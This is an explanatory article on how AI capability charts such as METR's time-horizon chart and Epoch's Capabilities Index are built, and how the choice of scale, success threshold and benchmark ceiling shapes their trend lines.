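# How the shape of AI capability charts changes over time, and why a fixed trend line can mislead

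## What a capability chart plots and how a trend line is fitted

A capability chart is a graph of progress in artificial intelligence. Each point represents one AI model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its result on some measure of ability on the vertical axis. Researchers draw a trend line through the points and often extend it beyond the last one to estimate when models will reach a level that none has reached yet.

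Two capability charts recur in arguments about the speed of AI progress. One, from the research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), shows the length of software tasks a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls it the most famous chart in AI. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The points on both charts have fallen close enough to a straight line that people extend it. Whether they should depends partly on how researchers compute the points and the slope.

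### The two axes

The horizontal axis shows each model's date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's chart, uses the date of the developer's first public announcement. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR ran its tests, so METR tested the closest available equivalents and plotted them at the original models' dates.

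Trend lines usually run through frontier models only, meaning models that scored higher on the measure than every model released before them. Companies also sell small, cheap models that are weaker than their best, so a line through every release would partly track the product mix. Because each frontier model sets a new record, the series can never fall. If progress stopped, the chart would show a gap on the right rather than a dip. A lucky test result also makes a model more likely to count as a frontier model, so it matters how noisy the scores are.

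The vertical scale can be linear or logarithmic. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as tall as the step from 100 to 110. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals (exponential growth) rises by the same distance in each interval on a logarithmic scale, which makes a straight line. On a linear scale, it makes a steepening curve.

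METR's data would be hard to read on a linear scale. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. On a linear chart 11 centimetres tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit a thirtieth of a millimetre above the bottom.

### METR's time horizon

Those seconds and minutes are time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, normally 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

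Kwa and colleagues began with a fixed suite of 170 tasks. It held 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection, lasting from a minute to 30 hours; seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each; and 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which they wrote so that the oldest models could pass some. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to write a much faster version of a program that backtests financial trades.

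The researchers then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The time rating of a task, t, is the geometric mean (an average taken on the logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. This leaves out many attempts, since only 286 of 558 succeeded on the longer tasks. For 21 tasks with no human timing, the researchers estimated the time.

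Next, each AI model attempted every task about eight times, working through software that let it run commands and use tools. The researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure, using a human-level threshold where a task had a continuous score. To each model's results they fitted this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

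The horizon at other success rates can be calculated from h and β. For 80%, it is h divided by 4 to the power 1/β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). The success rate of a model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would decline gradually, from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 36% on two-hour tasks and 12% on ten-hour tasks, with no sudden drop at one hour.

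The formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 models by allowing the relation between difficulty and doublings of human time to curve. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for models, so a model needs little improvement to double its time horizon there.

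### What a time horizon does not mean

People misread time horizons often enough that METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on their limits in January 2026. A five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of human labour half the time, not that it can work alone for five hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a human would. An employer also cannot safely hand over every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon, since that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

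A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives GPT-5 as an example in the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon as METR then measured it, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

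The time horizon also depends on the kind of work tested and on whose working times are used for comparison. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The human baseline is a competent person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to complete a set of real fixes to METR's own code, and that the models' performance matched what would be predicted from the contractors' times.

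The estimates are rough. Kwa's note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Kwa therefore sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record.

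### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index starts from a different problem. Most AI tests (benchmarks) are useful for only a few years before the best models nearly solve them, and two models released years apart may have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which joins many benchmarks into one scale:

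score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all the values of C, D and α together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

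The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking α to match. Ho and colleagues settled the matter by convention: they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5 is 66% more capable, because a different choice of zero would give a different percentage. Only differences carry information, and their size means something only by comparison with other differences on the same scale. (The published index uses a rescaled version of these numbers.)

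The two formulas are nearly the same. Both are item response models, a family from educational testing in which success on a test item depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. For METR, ability is log h and difficulty is log t. A standard item response model estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results, but METR bases it on human working time. Epoch does estimate difficulty from results, but it uses average scores on whole benchmarks because results on single questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from C to the logarithm of METR's horizon fits well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). A fixed gain in capability therefore goes with multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor.

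### From points to a slope

All of this only places the points. The trend line needs a second fit, an ordinary least-squares regression of log h on release date:

log h = a + b × date

The fitted a and b are the values that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The horizon doubles whenever log h rises by ln 2, about 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by b. For the ECI, the same regression uses C directly, so the slope is in units per year. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.55 for frontier models.

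For example, in METR's tables for TH1.1, the task suite it introduced in January 2026, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days later. GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings (2^5.9 ≈ 61). Dividing 877 days by 5.9 gives roughly 148 days per doubling.

That figure is hard to trust because it comes from two points, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. METR's intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Pairing the ends of these intervals to get the slowest and fastest growth gives doubling times of 215 and 107 days. The true uncertainty is smaller, since errors tend to push the estimates for all models in the same direction. METR's regression through its TH1.1 estimates for frontier models since 2023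 gave 131 days. Another complication is that about three of the 5.9 doublings lie below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder.

The slope of a trend line through many models is more reliable than the height of any single point. If METR had overstated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would double and every point would move up by the same distance on the logarithmic scale, so b would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that grow with task length can change the slope. Assigning stronger professionals to harder tasks would produce such an error, but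 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this. METR also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1.

### The line of March 2025 and what extending it assumes

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes the doubling time from an early version of their paper, 212 days. The current version gives 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. At 207 days per doubling, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year. Their paper already noted that growth might have been faster since 2024.

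The paper forecasts when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from o3's 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings, which at 207 days each would end in December 2028. The paper's central estimate is somewhat later, mid-2029, because it extrapolates from the fitted line and o3 sits above that line.

Any such extension assumes that the measure stays the same. If METR switched to timing experienced maintainers, the new points would drop by a large factor and a line drawn across the switch would be meaningless. It also assumes the same tasks, or at least new ones of the same kind. METR has since revised its suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its capability measurements again in November 2026. A line extended to one month also reaches task lengths that the original suite did not cover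 at all, and it is partly undecided what a one-month horizon would consist of. Most months-long human projects involve working with other people, as Kwa's note points out, but every task in METR's suite is self-contained.

The remaining assumption is that the causes of progress carry on as before, since a regression on release date has no terms for computing power, research staff or training methods. Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in computing power could flatten their projection, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could steepen it. Kwa and colleagues gave their one-month forecast an 80% interval about two years wide, but that interval reflects noise in the tasks, runs, models and human timings. They say most of their uncertainty lay outside the interval, in future changes to the trend and in whether results on the test tasks carry over to real work.

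## How the choice of vertical scale decides the shape of the curve

On evenly spaced axes, the ECI climbs at a fairly steady rate, while METR's time horizon for the same models stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI rises nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures carry much the same information. Their curves differ mostly because of the units on the vertical axis.

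### What "accelerating" and "exponential" require of a scale

Measurement theory sorts scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only order, as places in a race show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. Length, weight and minutes of work are measured on ratio scales.

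The kind of scale determines which transformations of the vertical axis are allowed. An ordinal scale allows any transformation that keeps the order, including taking logarithms or exponentials. An interval scale allows only stretching and shifting (replacing y with ay + b, where a is positive), and a ratio scale allows only stretching.

Progress is accelerating if the gain in each period exceeds the gain in the period before. Comparing these gains requires at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 1, 2 and 3. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 describe the models equally well, and so do the logarithms of the original scores, 0, 0.69 and 1.10. Progress is steady on the first set of numbers, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third.

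"Exponential" is a stricter term, because growth by the same factor each year is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. On an interval scale, which has no true zero, one can still say that the yearly gains grow by a constant factor, because moving the zero doesn't change the gains.

A percentage score is a ratio scale for the share of questions answered, and minutes are a ratio scale for working time, but problems arise when people treat either as a scale of capability.

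### The argument that AI capability has no good vertical axis

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum develops this objection. It begins with the questions people want the charts to answer, such as whether AI is speeding up or hitting a wall, and whether a new model was a big leap. These questions are about amounts, so they make sense only if capability is measured on an interval scale.

The author then argues that test scores do not provide such a scale. A rise from 10% to 20% might take a small improvement and a rise from 80% to 90% a large one, or the reverse, depending on which questions the test's designers chose. Scores can usually rank test-takers, but they don't show that a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

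Item response models convert scores into distances, but those distances depend on the curve researchers choose. Epoch's formula uses the S-shaped curve σ, which is a convention. With a discrimination of 1, the formula places a model that scores 88% on a benchmark two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% one unit below. A curve with thinner tails could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Epoch's method also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and steepness.

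The author concedes that swapping one reasonable curve for another barely changes the overall picture. A more serious worry is that designers write new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the spacing between models partly reflects which tests people wrote. The author offers a version of this as one explanation for the steeper slope since 2024.

In a plot of the logarithm of METR's time horizon against the raw share of METR's tasks that each model solved, the points fell close to a straight line. Each doubling of the horizon went with an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved. For example, if successive models scored 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% and had horizons of 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours, a chart of their scores would rise steadily, while a chart of their horizons would bend sharply upward.

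This near-equivalence follows partly from the method. Every model attempts the same tasks, so the number it solves nearly determines its fitted ability, and in METR's formula ability is log h. The method does not guarantee that difficulty for models will follow the logarithm of human time, and the author accepts that this was a genuine finding. But the author suggests that it may be a finding about people. If each added step of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, then steady gains in ability will look exponential when measured in minutes, whether people or models make them. Psychologists do model human response times this way, and METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code for the same fixes. This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of showing that the explanation is right.

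METR's figures put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain from this one version update would exceed all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Multiplying the minutes by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change this result, because the ratio between the two gains stays the same. Avoiding it requires a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one, and then the curve is no longer exponential.

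The numbers are uncertain. Lee's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, and at that value the step would almost vanish. But the same kind of step appears whenever the horizon more than doubles between two models, which happens sooner or later in a doubling series. The test case therefore still counts against the claim that AI *capability* is growing exponentially, but not against the claim that the *time horizon* is, because that claim is about minutes.

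### The reply that working time is a meaningful unit

One argument for measuring capability in minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that handles tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful. METR chose the unit for a related reason. Scores on existing tests were rising quickly, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the chart, said it was unclear how that corresponded to real-world impact.

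The essay's author considers this the best available defence but still a weak one, because horizons are only loosely linked to economic value. Completing eight-hour tasks is not the same as doing a day's work. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, AI's measured effect on programmers' speed in METR's own studies went from a slowdown of roughly 20% to a speed-up of roughly 20%, with many caveats. Conversely, coding agents changed the way many programmers work, yet the author sees no bend in the horizon curve at that point. To measure economic value, the author would rather look at revenue and employment.

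Another reason to use the logarithmic scale, which does not depend on what capability is, is that straight lines drawn on it have predicted better. GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, at 214 minutes, were released 877 days apart. A straight line through those two points reaches Opus 4.6's 719 minutes in May 2031 on a linear scale and in April 2026 on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic released the model in February 2026. The line on the linear scale does not reach even the five-hour lower end of the model's interval until the end of July 2026.

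Two points make a crude test, but forecasters have a practical reason to use the logarithmic chart, because later results have roughly followed a straight line extended on it. This doesn't tell us whether one doubling is as big an advance as another.

### The stretch where longer tasks are barely harder

Doublings could still be equal in the narrower sense that each adds the same amount of difficulty on METR's own tasks. To test this, Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen replaced the straight line that METR's formula assumes with a spline, a smooth curve pieced together from simple polynomials. They used one spline for all 26 AI models and let it rise quickly or slowly but never fall. In the fuller version of their analysis, they also let the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks vary around the curve, and they accounted for related tasks and repeated attempts.

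Because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, it is much easier for a model's horizon to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the logarithmic chart. The predicted chance of success differs little between models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes, whatever the task length.

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to better, so the researchers tested it on tasks it had not seen. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group using a curve fitted to the other four. Both versions of their curve beat the straight-line baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy, though some of the margins could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates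 for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same.

The analysis largely assumes the human times are accurate, but for 29% of the tasks the time is an expert's estimate because METR lacked a usable human timing. Errors in those estimates could explain part of the flat stretch.

Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each model's fitted ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly reproduced METR's published horizons on the logarithmic chart (R² = 0.996), and the match was visibly closer than that of Fithian and Nguyen's own corrected time horizons. METR's trend line may therefore reflect ability on the test, labelled in minutes, more than it reflects working time. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute that METR's estimates grow exponentially, but they warn that the relation between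 difficulty and log time is not guaranteed to be linear beyond the current limit of about 30 hours.

### How small gains in step reliability compound

Why would a modest gain in ability multiply the length of task a model can complete? One answer comes from treating a task as a chain. Suppose the task has n steps, the agent must get every step right, and it succeeds at each with the same independent probability p. It finishes with probability pⁿ. Setting that to one half gives the length of chain it completes half the time:

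n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 95% the number of steps rises to about 14, and at 99% to about 69. When errors are rare, this number is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it.

Four successive models might have step reliabilities of 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. A chart of reliability shows gains of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, so progress appears to be running out. An equally correct chart of the chain length each model completes half the time shows about 7, 14, 27 and 55 steps, so growth appears exponential.

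*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, takes its title from this effect. To separate executing a long task from planning it and knowing the relevant facts, the researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, then made a simple synthetic task longer and longer. Larger models carried on correctly for many more steps than small ones, even where the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. But the probability p of getting a step right fell as the chain grew, partly because models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering were much less prone to this.

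METR had made a similar observation about its own agents, which seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Toby Ord worked the idea out for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, however far it has got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

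p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

On Ord's account, the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter per model instead of two. His account also implies that if the horizon doubles every seven months, the hazard rate (the rate of failure per unit of task time) halves over the same period.

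He noticed at the time that people did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was still above 20%. Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data in which the hazard can change over time:

p(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Because of these findings, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

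He may have conceded too much. The pooled curve would look as though the hazard were falling even if each task had a constant hazard, as long as some tasks were riskier per minute than others, because successes on long tasks would come mostly from the safer ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever METR's slope β is below 1, exactly the same pooled curve could come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

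If failures were random slips, a model with even odds on a task would get the same result in all eight attempts less than 1% of the time. Across METR's data, Fithian and Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, while their baseline model predicted about 60% for independent attempts. Much of the time, then, a model either can do a given task or cannot. Zhao used the repeated attempts to test whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. For five frontier models in the original suite, and under assumptions the data cannot verify, the results were evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In TH1.1, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The same pattern could also appear if human time is only a loose measure of some tasks' difficulty.

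Compounding is therefore a good explanation of how small improvements can multiply a time horizon, but it has much less support as an explanation of why an agent fails a particular task.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the debate over emergent abilities

The same formula can also make smooth progress look like a sudden jump when the length of the chain is fixed and p rises. A model that must get ten symbols right in a row succeeds 0.1% of the time when p is 0.5, 3% when it is 0.7, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. A chart of completed answers therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

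Researchers argued about such jumps for several years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They plotted scores against the computation used in training, not against release date. On tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores stayed near zero or chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. This alarmed some people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear in a large model without any warning signs in smaller ones. The paper cautioned that scoring by exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence.

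Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. They rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many symbols were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, and the jump became a gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

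*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their error in predicting text during training. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until this error fell below a threshold, and the threshold still appeared when the researchers used a continuous score. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the subject in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which found that a smooth rise in the probability of the right answer is not enough to forecast multiple-choice accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer.

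Strict scoring thus explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. The smooth measure is not always better, because someone who needs the product of two numbers gains nothing from an answer with only most of its digits right.

METR's chart largely avoids this problem, even though METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Its tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, and models start succeeding at different tasks at different times, so averaging over the whole suite smooths out most of the jumps.

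### The 50% bar and the 80% bar

The success rate used to define the horizon is another arbitrary choice in the vertical axis of METR's headline chart. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), so a 12-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to about 71 minutes at 80% when β is 0.6. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much more, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the assumed curve, as the table shows for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

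| Required success rate | METR's formula, β = 0.6 | METR's formula, β = 0.86 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 56 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 10 minutes |

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at 16 hours or more, and some commentators declared the chart broken. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and his main complaint was the low bar for success. He argued that the model had exceeded the range of METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate, which he called arbitrary. He said there was plenty of headroom left at 80%, and no data at 95% or 99%. In his view, reliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and a chart based on a 50% success rate does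 not measure it.

Marcus is right about the level. A company that sends an agent's work straight to customers has little use for one that succeeds half the time, although a programmer who checks each result and discards the failures may be happy with it. The objection matters less for the trend. Marcus describes METR's 80% chart as having the same general shape at much lower values, and Witkin, another critic, also finds a similar rate of improvement in *Against the METR graph*. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* quotes 2025 data in which the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes. Because the first is about four times the second, the 80% line reaches any given length about two doublings, or 14 months, after the 50% line.

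The 50% and 80% horizon lines run parallel only if β stays the same from one model to the next. Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% then moves every point down by the same distance on the logarithmic scale, without changing the slope. If β falls over time, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had an outstanding 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. Based on figures in the Effective Altruism Forum essay, the 50% horizon rose by a factor of about 2.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by a factor of only about 1.4. This difference could be chance, because estimates for single models are noisy.

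The 80% figures also depend on modelling choices that hardly matter at 50%. Zhao notes an analysis by Jonas Moss that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The success curve for a typical task then differs from the average over all tasks, and the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten. The uncertainty is even greater at 99%. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's formula fit the observed results about equally well, and each is preferred for seven of the models tested. But Ord calculates that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the one from METR's formula.

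The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be widening on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula, applied to the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16.

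This is a rough calculation from four numbers. Both 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. But the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that pattern holds, the choice of success threshold changes the slope of the trend as well as its height.

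## How a test's ceiling bends the curve

A percentage score can't go above 100, so a chart of percentage scores must eventually flatten, however fast the models improve. A time horizon has no such limit, at least in principle.

### Steady progress drawn as an S

Epoch's formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), shows how scores change as they approach the ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has a discrimination α of 1 and the best model's capability C rises by one unit a year, which statisticians call a logit. C minus the benchmark's difficulty D then equals the natural logarithm of the model's odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its score.

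| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Score with a 25% floor and a 93% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | | 33% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 43% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 59% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 90% |

An observer in year 2 would see progress accelerating, and an observer in year 5 would see it stalling, though capability grew by the same amount every year. The S-shape comes entirely from the test. (Some forecasters fit a logistic curve to progress itself, which is a separate claim that a later section takes up.)

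The slope of the score curve at any score p is α × p(1 − p). When α is 1, the score rises with capability at a rate of 25 points per logit at a score of 50%, 9 at 90%, and 3 at 97%.

The bottom of the scale hides progress in the same way. A model that climbs from five logits below a test's difficulty to three below has made two years of progress at this pace, but its score goes only from 0.7% to 4.7%. The score then starts to rise steeply, and people may think the ability appeared suddenly.

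### Guessing and faulty questions

On many tests, the real floor and ceiling are not 0% and 100%. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test gets about 25%, and a question with a wrong answer key marks a correct answer as wrong. Adding a floor g and a ceiling c to the formula gives:

score = g + (c − g) × σ(α(C − D))

The last column of the table uses values close to those of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics. Lee notes that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by GPT-4o with 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2% in 2025. The gains shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5, so progress seems to be ending.

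The two gains are 0.47 and 0.45 when converted into logits with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, so progress is nearly constant. With a ceiling of 100% they are 0.22 and 0.17, so progress still slows. With a ceiling of 92% they are 0.57 and 0.63, so progress speeds up. An error of one percentage point in the estimated share of bad questions can make steady progress look like acceleration, so we can learn almost nothing about the pace of progress from scores this close to the ceiling.

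Faulty items are common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied. They counted problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test material that had leaked into training data.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, asks a model to fix real software problems and runs hidden tests on the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%.

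The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model can score higher by remembering what the hidden tests require. Scores above the ceiling for a model that had not seen the problems may therefore reflect memory. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September.

Epoch also had to correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose hardest part is Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The old ceiling may have been well above 58%, because not every error causes a right answer to be marked wrong, but readers could not have determined the ceiling from the old scores.

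### How long hard tests have lasted

The S-curve can also be used to estimate roughly how long a test stays useful. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of 4.4 logits when α is 1, so a test lasts 4.4 years if capability rises by one logit a year. A wider mix of easy and hard questions lowers α, which makes the test last longer.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

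The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the correction could explain some of the rise, but probably not much. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable because of errors, removing them would have raised the 2025 score only from 5% to about 9%.

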